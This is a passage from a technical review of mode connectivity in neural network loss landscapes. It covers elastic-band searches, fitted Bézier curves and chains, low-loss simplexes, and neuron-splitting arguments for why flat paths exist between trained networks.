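Ten networks form 45 pairs, but nine paths are enough to link them all and give an upper bound on the peak loss between every pair. The search starts by connecting one network to each of the other nine. It then removes the path with the highest peak loss, which splits the networks into two groups, and runs AutoNEB between a new pair with one member in each group. If the new path has a lower peak, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the search restores the old path and tries another pair across the same split. It moves on to the path with the next-highest peak only when it has tried every pair across that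 split.

For example, suppose that paths from A reach B with a peak of 0.02, C with 0.03 and D with 0.30. Removing the path from A to D disconnects D from the other minima. If a new search from B to D finds a peak of 0.04, the bounds for A to D and C to D both fall from 0.30 to 0.04, because both routes can now go through B. There is no need to repeat the failed direct search from A to D.

The procedure approximates a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the networks with the lowest total peak loss. Of all the routes between two networks that the known paths provide, the one through such a tree has the lowest peak loss. The search was stopped once the remaining peaks were similar, to save computation.

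They then averaged the peaks over the paths in the tree, so the published figures describe the best paths found and leave out failed direct searches. The average over all 45 pairs can't be lower than the tree average and is usually higher, because the worst links in the tree set the bound for a disproportionate share of pairs.

### The 2018 measurements

Draxler and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture from different random starts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The architectures ranged from plain networks with a single convolutional layer to ResNets and DenseNets, which are deep networks with connections that skip layers. The ten deep networks of each kind computed different functions, since the sets of test photographs that any two of them misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

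| Network and data | Training loss at the minima | Training loss at the path's peak | Ratio | Rise in test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

CNN-12 has one convolutional layer with 12 channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image). The number after "ResNet" and the first number after "DenseNet" show how many layers the network has.

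As the paper reports, deeper and wider networks generally have a lower peak loss, but this is much less true of the barrier, the height of the peak above the minima. On CIFAR-100, widening the one-layer network from 12 to 96 channels lowered the peak from 1.90 to 1.33, but the loss at the minima fell by almost as much, so the barrier only shrank from 0.286 to 0.276. On CIFAR-10, the same change cut the barrier from 0.095 to 0.058. Adding depth did not consistently lower the barrier either. Among the ResNets on CIFAR-100, it was 0.065 with 8 layers and 0.255 with 56.

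Draxler and colleagues expected a better-tuned search to find lower paths, so the true barriers between the 56-layer networks may be smaller.

### How flat are the paths?

Whether "essentially no barriers" is a fair description depends on what the peaks are compared with. They are small relative to the loss of an untrained network that gives every class equal probability, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The peak is 0.2% of this loss for DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10 and about 6% for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100.

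The peaks look much larger when compared with the loss at the minima. The highest ratio in the study is 8.0, for DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-100, where the loss rises from 0.0101 to 0.0808. Draxler and colleagues argue that this ratio is hard to interpret, because the loss at the minima can approach zero when a network fits its data perfectly, so even a path with a negligible barrier could have a very large ratio.

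Their reply is convincing for some of the networks. The loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so e^(−loss) is a typical value of p (its geometric mean). For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, this value falls from 99.9% at the minima to 99.5% at the peak, which is hard to call a barrier even though the loss rises almost sixfold. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it falls from 96% to 74%, a substantially worse fit to the training data.

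During training, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 first reaches a loss as low as the highest loss on its path after 71 of 136 passes through the training data, so the network at that highest point fits the data about as well as one halfway through training. The 100-layer DenseNet first reaches the highest loss on its own path after 205 of 266 passes.

Performance on new photographs changes less. Along the ResNet-56 paths, the average test loss rises from 1.64 at the minima to a peak of 1.66, and the test error rises from 30.3% to 32.4%. Among all the deep networks, test error rises by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

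"Essentially no barriers" is therefore a reasonable summary for the deep networks on CIFAR-10 and for the 100-layer DenseNet on both datasets, but "low barriers" fits the ResNets on CIFAR-100 better. In both cases, the paths connect the ten networks within the sublevel set at the height of the tree's highest peak. A connected manifold of minima would also require the networks to be connected at the loss of the minima, which the paths do not show.

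### Barriers in very small networks

In large networks, a search can only give an upper bound on the barrier, but researchers can survey the loss landscape of very small networks thoroughly enough to give good evidence that a barrier is real. David Wales's group at Cambridge uses an elastic band only as a first step. It then refines the high points of the band into exact saddles of index 1 and follows the loss downhill on each side to find which two minima each saddle connects. Repeating this maps the minima and the saddles between them. Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics*, put the practical limit at perhaps 10,000 variables, about a hundredth of the number of weights in DenseNet-40-12.

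The group displays its maps as disconnectivity graphs. Each branch ends at the loss of one minimum, and two branches merge at the lowest in a series of loss thresholds that a known path between their minima stays below. A minimum spanning tree contains the same information about peak losses.

Ballard and colleagues applied these tools in 2016 in *Energy landscapes for a machine learning application to series data*. Their networks had one hidden layer and predicted which of four stable arrangements a cluster of three atoms would settle into. According to Draxler and colleagues, the networks with three neurons had high barriers, which disappeared when neurons were added.

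The number of minima, however, rose with the number of hidden neurons. In *Perspective*, Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) count 162 minima with three hidden neurons and 19,045 with six, while the number of index-1 saddles grew from 1,504 to 34,052. A landscape can have many more minima and still have lower barriers if the new minima are shallow dents in the floor of a broad basin. The loss also included a penalty on large weights, which tends to break up continuous sets of equally good solutions into separate minima.

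Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a still simpler task, XOR, which has four examples and a correct output of 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. With one or two hidden neurons, some minima fitted the examples badly. With three to six hidden neurons and a weak penalty on large weights, every minimum except the trivial one, where all weights are zero, fitted all four examples. This spurious minimum existed at every network size, but it can be shallow. In the network with one hidden neuron, the pass leading out of it was only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ higher than the minimum. Extra neurons mostly added solutions with slightly different losses. Draxler and colleagues also use XOR, to illustrate how one spare neuron can open a path.

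Small networks do not always have high barriers. Das and Wales (2017), in *Machine learning landscapes and predictions for patient outcomes*, trained small networks to predict deaths in hospital, and report that most of the landscapes their group had studied seemed to have a single funnel, where the route down to the global minimum crosses only relatively low barriers. Ballard and colleagues found the same shape in a network with ten hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Draxler and colleagues object that this network misclassified 14.8% of digits, while a linear classifier misclassifies only 12%. Ballard's group had trained it on only 1,000 examples to keep the survey manageable, so the network's landscape was weak evidence about networks that perform well.

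All the endpoints in the 2018 study came from training, so it could not detect barriers around good solutions that training never finds. Gamst and Walker constructed such a solution by hand in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017). Their ReLU network had 136 weights and five hidden layers of five neurons each, and its output was a rapid sawtooth added to a smooth curve. They then trained 320,000 networks of the same size to reproduce this output. None found the perfect fit, and most learned a smoothed version without the sawtooth.

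On elastic-band paths from the perfect solution to a hundred of the trained networks, the loss rose steeply at first and then stayed flat, with slight bumps, for most of the path. However, the loss was much higher between the images than at them, which weakens the evidence for these flat stretches. Gamst and Walker attribute the difference to sharply curved valleys. AutoNEB's extra images are meant to reduce such differences.

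On these paths, the main obstacle to training may be finding the steep descent more than crossing any barrier, since the descent occupies a tiny part of a 136-dimensional space. Gamst and Walker add that in a larger network, such as one with ten layers of ten neurons, these local minima tend to become saddles and training can learn more complex functions.

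## Fitting curves and surfaces of low loss

Some methods train a whole curve between two minima at once, whereas string and elastic-band searches move a row of separate networks and respace them along the way. The curve's shape depends on a few adjustable points in weight space, often just one, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower the loss at random points along the curve. Garipov and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 and found that a curve with a single bend was enough to join modern image classifiers.

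### Training the bend

Let w₁ and w₂ be the two trained networks and θ a third weight setting, the bend. As t runs from 0 to 1, a quadratic Bézier curve follows

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

and a chain of two straight segments follows

φ(t) = (1 − 2t)w₁ + 2tθ for t ≤ ½, and φ(t) = 2(1 − t)θ + (2t − 1)w₂ for t ≥ ½.

The chain passes through θ, while the Bézier curve only bends towards it. In both cases the quantity to minimise is the average loss over t,

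ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt.

Each training step draws a random t, builds the network φ(t) and computes the gradient of its loss on a batch of examples. The endpoints stay fixed and the bend moves by

θ ← θ − η c(t) ∇L(φ(t)),

where c(t) is the coefficient of θ in the curve's formula, such as 2t(1 − t) for the Bézier curve. Points near the endpoints therefore have little influence on θ. The method stores three networks instead of a hundred, and a pass through the training data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

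Averaging the loss over t differs slightly from averaging it over the curve's length. If a curve crosses a high-loss stretch within a short interval of t, that stretch adds little to the average over t. Averaging over length would weight the stretch by its length, but the gradient of that average is intractable for Bézier curves. Garipov's group computed both averages for the fitted curves and found them nearly equal.

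Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output using its mean and standard deviation over the data. After training, the network uses stored averages of these statistics. A network between the endpoints of the curve has no stored averages of its own, and interpolating between those of the endpoints gives wrong values. Garipov and colleagues therefore recomputed the statistics with one extra pass over the data at each point they tested. Without this pass, a good network on the curve could have a high measured loss, which would look like a barrier.

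### The 2018 curves

The table gives some of their results. The losses include a penalty on large weights, and each endpoint figure is for the worse of the two endpoints.

| Network and data | Curve | Training loss: endpoint | Average | Highest | Test error: endpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Bézier | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| | Chain | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 7.0% | 7.3% |
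| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | Bézier | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| | Chain | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Bézier | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| | Chain | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | Bézier | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| | Chain | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.109 | 24.4% | 26.1% |

On the straight lines between the same CIFAR-10 networks, the training loss peaked between 2.2 and 2.6, about the same as for random guessing. The method also joined two recurrent networks that predict the next word of a text. Test perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose from 79 to 84 along the curve and to 616 along the straight line.

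The curves are not unique. Two chains fitted between the same two VGG-16 networks with different random seeds had bends 29.6 units apart, although both searches started from the same midpoint. The networks were 50 units apart.

Constant accuracy along a path is weak evidence that the loss is also constant. In a ReLU network with n layers and no batch normalisation, multiplying the weights of every layer by s and the biases of layer i by sⁱ multiplies all the outputs by sⁿ, so the ranking of the classes, and with it the accuracy, stays the same for every s above zero. Shrinking one network almost to the origin and growing the other from there therefore gives a path that keeps its accuracy everywhere except at the origin, although the loss rises substantially. The fitted curves do more than rescale the endpoints. Averaging the predictions of one endpoint with those of a point at least 40% of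 the way along the ResNet-164 curve worked as well as averaging those of both endpoints, so the curve passes through networks that make different mistakes.

This observation led Garipov and colleagues to propose Fast Geometric Ensembling in the same paper, a method that doesn't require fitting a curve. Starting about 80% of the way through training a network, it raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two to four passes through the data, saves a copy of the network each time the rate reaches its low point, and combines the copies' predictions. With the computation needed to train one ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the ensemble had an error of 20.2%, against 21.5% for a single network. With three times as much computation, its advantage was smaller, at 18.2% against 18.6% for an ensemble of independently trained networks, and for ResNets on CIFAR-10 the independently trained networks did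 better.

### What an average can hide

The two-neuron network from earlier sections, with loss (a·b − 1)², shows how an average-loss objective behaves. A semicircle of zero loss joins its solutions a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0). A one-bend chain cannot follow the semicircle, and the best bend has the form a = b = (0, h). The average loss on the chain is then

4/3 − (1 + h²) + (1 + h²)²/5,

which is smallest at h² = 1.5. The bend itself has a loss of 0.25 there, so the fitted "connecting" network is worse than the two it connects. A slightly smaller h gives a lower peak and a higher average.

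| Path | Average loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.533 | 1.000 |
| Chain, lowest average | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Chain, lowest peak | 0.085 | 0.172 |
| Bézier curve, lowest average | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| Bézier curve, lowest peak | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Semicircle | 0 | 0 |

The true barrier is zero, so every positive peak in the table comes from the restricted shape of the path. Adding bends lowers the peak, and a chain with four bends can be exactly flat if it alternates between changing the incoming and outgoing weights.

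In large networks, the average loss along a path can be a less reliable guide to its peak. A spike with a mean height of 1 that covers 1% of the range of t adds only 0.01 to the average. For ResNet-158, the Bézier curve and the chain have the same average training loss, but the chain's peak is more than twice as high. The Wide ResNet chain has a lower average training loss than its endpoints, but its test error reaches 10.4% at one point.

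In *SAM-on-the-Curve*, Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) fitted a Bézier curve with two adjustable points between two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 85.8% along the curve, close to the endpoints' 87%, but fell to 76.4% at the midpoint. Their ResNet-18 curve stayed above 90% throughout, but moving a distance of 0.05 off the curve at its midpoint, in the direction that increased the loss most, raised the loss by 0.69. Training the curve on the worst loss within that distance, instead of the loss on the curve itself, cut the rise to 0.36. They tested only one pair of endpoints per architecture, so it is unclear how typical these figures are.

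### Splitting a path where it is too high

Dynamic string sampling, which Freeman and Bruna published in 2016, controls the peak directly. It minimises no average. The researcher chooses a threshold L₀ and trains two networks down to it. The algorithm then works recursively:

1. Measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks. If it never exceeds L₀, stop.
2. Otherwise take the highest point on the line, or simply the midpoint, and train from there until the loss is below L₀.
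3. Insert the new network, called a bead, between the two, and repeat the procedure on each half.

In the two-neuron example, the first bead moves to the top of the semicircle after a small push off the saddle at the midpoint. The loss then peaks at 0.25 on each of the two segments. Each further round halves the spacing between beads, which lowers the peaks just as it did for the string method. With beads trained to zero loss, it takes three beads to meet a threshold of 0.1 and seven to meet a threshold of 0.01.

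Freeman and Bruna saw the same growth in real networks, where paths needed more beads and became longer relative to the straight line as the threshold fell. For digit recognition, the paths stayed nearly straight almost up to the best accuracy then available, but on CIFAR-10 they were already long at a test accuracy of 80%. The number of beads would double at each level if every new segment failed the test, but in practice it levelled off, at least above some critical threshold.

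Unlike a fitted curve, a finished string is guaranteed to have low loss along its whole length, provided the program checks each segment finely enough. However, the path has many pieces. Garipov and colleagues objected that the method had difficulty reaching even 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while theirs connected far more accurate networks using a path with one bend.

### From curves to volumes

If many different bends work, they may themselves form a connected region. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, searched for such regions in the form of simplexes, the family of shapes that begins with the segment, the triangle and the tetrahedron. Their method keeps the trained networks as fixed corners and adds shared corners one at a time. For each new corner it minimises

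(1/5) Σ L(φ_h) − λ log V,

where φ₁ to φ₅ are random points in the current shape, V is its volume and λ sets how strongly the search favours a large shape. Without the volume term, a new corner could settle among the old ones and add nothing.

For two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the volume fell from a maximum of about 10⁵ to 10⁻⁴ when an eleventh shared corner was added. The paper concludes that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. Any point in the simplex of shared corners can be the bend of a low-loss chain. Another run linked seven trained networks through nine shared corners.

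Sampling is a less reliable check on a volume than on a curve. Benton and colleagues tested 25 random networks from each shape, and all classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. But if 5% of a shape's volume were bad, 25 random points would all miss it more than a quarter of the time. The result is evidence for a large region of mostly good networks around the tested solutions, though it falls well short of establishing their broader claim that all solutions found by standard training lie in one such volume.

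Skorokhodov and Burtsev optimised many points at once so that a plot of the loss formed a chosen pattern. Benton and colleagues mention that one of the patterns was a cow. Because researchers have so much freedom to choose the slice, a striking shape in a two-dimensional plot is poor evidence about the surrounding landscape.

### One centre, many solutions

A set is star-shaped if one of its points, the centre, can be joined to all the others by straight lines that stay inside the set. Lin, Li and Wu (2024) asked in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* whether a finite group of solutions has such a centre, which may be a newly trained network outside the group.

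Their main proof concerns a teacher–student setting with ReLU units, output weights fixed at 1, and M teacher units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. At zero loss, every student unit is either idle or a positive multiple of one teacher unit, and the multipliers for each teacher unit add up to 1. The straight line between two solutions has zero loss exactly when no student unit is a multiple of one teacher unit in the first solution and of a different one in the second.

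A student network with four units can reproduce a teacher with two in more than one way. In solution A, student units 1 and 2 together reproduce the first teacher unit, and units 3 and 4 the second. In solution B, units 1 and 3 reproduce the first, and units 2 and 4 the second. The straight line between A and B is not flat, because units 2 and 3 switch teacher units. In a third solution, the centre, unit 1 alone reproduces the first teacher unit, unit 4 alone reproduces the second, and units 2 and 3 are idle. The line from the centre to A is flat, because units 1 and 2 only redistribute their shares, as do units 3 and 4. The line to B is flat for the same reason.

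A centre for k solutions needs, for each teacher unit, a student unit that has no conflicting role in any of them. This gets rapidly harder as k grows. For solutions drawn uniformly from all the minima, Lin and colleagues prove that a centre exists with probability at least

1 − M(1 − 1/Mᵏ)^(K − kM),

where K is the number of student units. With four teacher units, the formula guarantees a 99% chance for two solutions at K = 101, for three at K = 393 and for five at K = 6,153. These widths are sufficient but may not be necessary. Trained students also tend to leave many units nearly idle, which should make conflicts rarer.

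Even in wide networks, some pairs need more than one bend. One of their counterexamples is the two-neuron pair from above with two more idle units. They show that if the bend itself must have zero loss, the average loss along a one-bend chain is at least 2/15, or about 0.133. In sufficiently wide linear networks, such pairs are exceptional, and two bends are always enough.

They searched for a centre by minimising the average loss on the lines from a candidate centre to all the solutions. With five independently trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the highest loss on the direct line between two solutions averaged 6.21 over the ten pairs, compared with 0.005 on the route through the centre. For ResNet-34 the figures were 3.28 and 0.010. Because these are peak losses, they are stronger evidence that loss stays low along the whole route than the average that the search minimised.

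When Lin's group added a penalty on distance, they found a chain between two ResNet-18 networks that was only 0.3% longer than the straight line, and accuracy along it never fell below 99.6%. By Pythagoras' theorem, the chain's bend is off the line by at most about 4% of the distance between the networks. The chains fitted in 2018 without such a penalty were between 1.6 and 3.5 times as long as the line.

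### Moving one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, returned to long paths made of many small steps. Their algorithm, Low-Loss Path Finding, starts at one network and walks to the other. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Move the weights of the selected layers slightly towards the destination, typically by 0.1% of the remaining distance.
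2. Rescale each of these layers so that the variance of its weights returns to its starting value.
3. Train briefly, until the loss falls below a threshold or a limit on the number of steps runs out.
4. Rescale again, and record the result as the next point on the path.

The rescaling compensates for averaging, which halves the variance when the two sets of weights are independent and have equal variance. Networks with shrunken weights are hard to train further. The choice of layers matters most. The search generally starts with the layers nearest the input and adds deeper ones in phases, because it may still be possible to move in a straight line one layer at a time when a straight line cannot join the two networks. For ResNet-18, the search got stuck at the barrier when it moved all the layers together throughout. Removing the rescaling raised the training loss on the path from 0.04 to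 about 0.2, and removing the training step raised it above 4.

A companion routine shrinks a network's weights towards zero while training keeps its loss low. This lets the method connect networks whose weights differ in overall size because they were trained with different learning rates or penalties on large weights.

Tian and colleagues repeated the search at least ten times for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, Deep Layer Aggregation and a compact convolutional transformer. Training loss stayed below 0.1 on all these paths. They also report paths for MobileNet, ShuffleNet, EfficientNet, RegNet, DenseNet and VGG. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, they ran two of the settings three times and the others once. Extra tuning lowered the peak loss for ResNet-18 to 0.006. Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 paths even where training loss stayed low.

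The paper describes its method as consistent and AutoNEB, the elastic-band program, as inconsistent, but gives no success rates. Its evidence is a handful of runs:

| Method and network (CIFAR-10) | Highest training loss on the path | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| AutoNEB, standard settings, ResNet-20, four runs | 0.52, 0.54, 1.54, 1.65 | 6.2 to 6.5 hours |
| AutoNEB, fast settings, ResNet-20, four runs | 1.24 to 4.20 | 1.9 hours |
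| Low-Loss Path Finding, ResNet-18 | 0.04 | 21 hours |

The comparison favours the new method, since ResNet-18 has about forty times as many weights as ResNet-20 and the search ran three times as long. Draxler and colleagues had reported an average peak of 0.032 for ResNet-20, but only after replacing bad paths with detours through other networks. That selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because searches that always peak above 0.5 would not produce nine links averaging 0.03. On the same transformers, AutoNEB failed on one pair that the new method joined with a peak just under 0.3. Tian's group chose that pair to illustrate the difference, so it is weak evidence of how often either method succeeds.

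Tian and colleagues make a more serious criticism of fitted curves, concluding that the 2018 results concern only nearby solutions. The training script that Garipov's group released uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. Two VGG-16 networks trained this way had closely aligned weights in most layers, while the weights of a third network, trained from another seed, were nearly perpendicular to those of the first. When Tian and colleagues fitted a curve between two networks with different seeds, the training loss along it peaked above 1.15.

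That conclusion does not follow from the script. The script uses PyTorch, whereas Garipov and colleagues ran their 2018 curve experiments in TensorFlow. They also state that the endpoints had different random initialisations. Lin's group also found flat paths with one bend between independently trained networks, including VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The failed fit suggests that curve fitting can depend on details of the set-up.

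The title of the first version of the 2026 paper described the low-loss space as "fully connected". The published version drops the phrase and presents a narrower hypothesis, that a low-loss path may always exist between independently trained solutions. The experiments are consistent with this hypothesis for the architectures tested. They could not establish the original claim, which also covers low-loss weight settings that training never reaches. The original claim does not hold for all networks, since Freeman and Bruna's network with two ReLU units has two equally good solutions with a real barrier between them.

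## Why spare neurons open flat paths

The searches in the previous sections find low-loss paths but do not explain why they exist. When a network has spare neurons, a few lines of algebra give part of the explanation. An idle neuron makes it possible to rearrange the others without changing the function the network computes, so the loss stays constant along the path. Connecting two networks that compute different functions also requires a second kind of step, which shifts the output from one set of neurons to another. How much the loss rises during this step depends on how many neurons each solution needs.

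### Moving a neuron into an empty slot

Take one hidden layer of ReLU units with every output weight fixed at 1, so that the network computes f(x) = Σ ReLU(w_i·x). For any number z and any c between 0 and 1,

ReLU(cz) + ReLU((1 − c)z) = ReLU(z).

When c is between 0 and 1, ReLU(cz) + ReLU((1 − c)z) = ReLU(z), because both terms on the left are zero when z is negative and add up to z when it is positive. Two units with weight vectors cA and (1 − c)A therefore produce the same total output as one unit with vector A. Replacing one neuron with two in this way is called neuron splitting. If the slot for cA starts empty, raising c from 0 to 1 moves the neuron into it without changing the network's function.

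Three such moves swap two units when a third slot is empty:

1. (A, B, 0) → (0, B, A), through the points ((1 − c)A, B, cA).
2. (0, B, A) → (B, 0, A), through (cB, (1 − c)B, A).
3. (B, 0, A) → (B, A, 0), through (B, cA, (1 − c)A).

Longer reorderings work the same way. Moving k neurons in a cycle takes k + 1 moves, so the worst case for ten neurons is five separate swaps of three moves each, or 15 moves. If a network has two hidden layers of ten neurons, and each layer gets one extra idle neuron, a path of at most 30 moves at constant loss connects any two of the network's 13 trillion orderings.

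Without the spare slot, the swap has a cost. Suppose A and B are perpendicular with length 1, the inputs are standard Gaussian, the correct answer is ReLU(A·x) + ReLU(B·x), and the loss is half the mean squared error. Halfway along the straight line from (A, B) to (B, A), both units have the vector (A + B)/2, and the network computes ReLU((A + B)·x). This is correct when A·x and B·x have the same sign. When the signs differ, which happens half the time, the output is too low by the smaller of |A·x| and |B·x|. The mean square of that smaller value is 1 − 2/π, so the loss at the midpoint is

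½ · ½ · (1 − 2/π) = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091.

A curved path can lower this peak but cannot remove it, because with only two units, (A, B) and (B, A) are the only settings with zero loss.

Freeman and Bruna used the same observation to construct a counterexample for any ReLU architecture. They generate the training data from a network, so that the network and all reorderings of its neurons have zero loss. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, and they argue that any path between two reorderings must change these regions and so raise the loss. The argument works only if the network needs all its neurons, because if one is idle, the three moves can reorder the others without raising the loss.

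The derivation holds at any loss. The moves preserve the network's function, so they connect reordered copies of a bad solution as well as those of a good one, but they cannot by themselves lead from a bad solution to a better one.

### Trained output weights, other nonlinearities and weight decay

Most networks also train their outgoing weights, and many use a nonlinearity σ other than ReLU. A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a can still trade places with an idle neuron, whose outgoing weight is zero. The idle neuron's incoming weights can change to w without affecting the output. Then, as c increases from 0 to 1, the old neuron's outgoing weight changes to (1 − c)a and the new neuron's to ca. These weights always sum to a, so the output stays the same while the old neuron becomes idle.

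Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, can change the loss during a split even when the network's output stays the same. In a ReLU network the path can stay flat if the split scales both layers, with √c·w and √c·a in one neuron and √(1 − c)·w and √(1 − c)·a in the other. The outputs still add up to the original, and so do the squared weights. Nonlinearities without ReLU's rescaling symmetry generally don't allow such a split, so the penalty changes along the path.

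Draxler and colleagues illustrate the move with XOR, the four-example task described earlier. Two hidden neurons, named Alice and Bob, are enough to solve it, but exchanging their roles directly misclassifies at least one example along the way. Adding a third neuron, Charlie, makes it possible to keep the loss at zero throughout the exchange. Charlie copies Bob, Bob changes into Alice while the next layer ignores its output, and Alice then takes over Bob's old role from Charlie. They add that a second layer of two neurons would also open a zero-loss path, so the spare capacity can come from depth as well as width.

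### From isolated points to one manifold

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out the structure of the whole set of minima when neuron moves are available. They assume that some smallest width r* reaches zero loss and that the solution at this width is unique apart from reordering its neurons. At that width, the network has r*! separate minima. Adding one neuron joins them into one connected set, and in a deeper network one extra neuron in each hidden layer does the same.

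In a network with one hidden layer, this set consists of flat pieces (affine subspaces), each with at least as many dimensions as there are extra neurons. In the smallest case, with one necessary neuron and one extra, the set has three pieces. In the first, neuron 2's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can take any value. In the second, the same is true of neuron 1. In the third, both neurons have the correct incoming weights, and their outgoing weights add up to the required value. The third piece touches the other two, so a path can go from the first to the second through the third.

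Splitting also creates critical points that are not global minima. When a network is too narrow to reach zero loss, splitting the neurons at one of its critical points to fill a wider network keeps the gradient at zero. One critical point of the narrow network therefore becomes a family of flat pieces in the wide one. Şimşek and colleagues prove that splitting a strict saddle (a critical point with a direction of negative curvature) always produces strict saddles. Splitting also turns some spurious minima into saddles.

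The number of pieces that come from one critical point with r neurons, in a network of width m, is

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, summed over i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. This is the number of ways to share r roles among m neurons with every role filled. The number of pieces that make up the global minima, T(r*, m), is larger than G(r*, m) because it also allows for neurons that are idle or cancel one another out. For r* = 4, with one critical point (apart from reordering) at each smaller width, the formulas give:

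| Width m | Pieces of the global minima | Pieces of other symmetry-induced critical points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 51 |
| 5 | 360 | 181 |
| 6 | 3,720 | 603 |
| 10 | 20,479,560 | 57,003 |

Larger minimal networks need more extra neurons before the pieces of the global minima outnumber those that come from critical points. With r* = 30 and one extra neuron, the pieces that come from a single critical point at width 29 outnumber those of the global minima by 6.6 to 1. For a fixed number of extra neurons h, this ratio grows roughly as r*/(2(h + 1)). Far above the minimal width, the pieces of the global minima are always more numerous.

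Şimşek and colleagues connect these counts to training. In their experiments, a student with five neurons learning from a teacher with four reached zero loss from only a fraction of 50 random starts, while a student with 45 neurons always reached it. But the counts only weakly explain the failures. At width 5 the global minima already have about twice as many pieces as the other critical points in the table, and the number of pieces does not determine how often training passes near one.

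Fifty students with ten hidden neurons each provided a better test of the geometry. All reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and the experimenters found that each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a teacher neuron or part of a group with no net effect. In these groups, 34 neurons had outgoing weights of zero and 54 belonged to pairs with equal incoming weights and cancelling outgoing ones. This agrees with their theorem that, with unlimited data covering all possible inputs, the connected set contains every zero-loss solution. The theorem requires a nonlinearity with suitable derivatives at zero. The standard sigmoid and softplus functions don't qualify because they have additional symmetries, so the experimenters used a weighted sum of the two.

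One neuron above the minimum satisfies the width condition, but uniqueness is harder to satisfy. It is a natural assumption when a teacher generates unlimited data, but many functions usually fit a finite dataset equally well. The formulas also exclude ReLU, whose rescaling symmetry adds further directions. The neuron moves themselves need only an idle neuron, so these restrictions don't affect them.

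### Connecting different functions

Reordering neurons cannot explain the flat paths that Draxler and colleagues found, because the networks at the two ends of each path made different mistakes. The researchers suggested informally that after a small change to one weight in a large network, the many others can adjust to compensate, and that repeating this can move the network far from its original weights. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* turned a related idea into a theorem.

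Suppose two networks A and B have one hidden layer, and each uses only half of its neurons. Rebuild B's working half in A's idle half, keeping the new outgoing weights at zero so that the output does not change. Then reduce the outgoing weights of A's half to zero while raising those of B's half to their proper values. Part of the way through, the network computes (1 − t)f_A + t·f_B. The usual losses are convex in the network's output, so

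L((1 − t)f_A + t·f_B) ≤ (1 − t)L(f_A) + t·L(f_B),

which is never above the higher endpoint. Finally, neuron moves put B's neurons into their original slots at constant loss. A straight line between the weights of A and B gives no such guarantee, because it blends the incoming weights as well, and the output is not convex in those.

Trained networks do not have exactly half their neurons idle, so *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* defines a weaker condition. A solution is ε-dropout stable if removing a suitable half of the neurons in each hidden layer, working back from the last, and rescaling the rest if needed, never raises the loss by more than ε. (Dropout is a training method that silences random neurons at each step.) Any two such solutions of a ReLU network are joined by a path whose loss is at most ε above that of the endpoint with the higher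 loss. The path consists of straight segments whose number grows in proportion to the network's depth.

Two further results shorten or improve the path. If noise added at one layer has little effect on later layers, ten segments are enough at any depth. If a much narrower network can also reach low loss, the path can pass through that network, so each endpoint needs to free only enough neurons to hold it. This lowers the bound on the barrier, and the path then has 13 segments.

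Of all the conditions in this section, this one comes closest to describing networks of ordinary size. It involves no comparison between width and the number of examples, and a researcher can test it by removing neurons. The paper reports such tests on two kinds of network:

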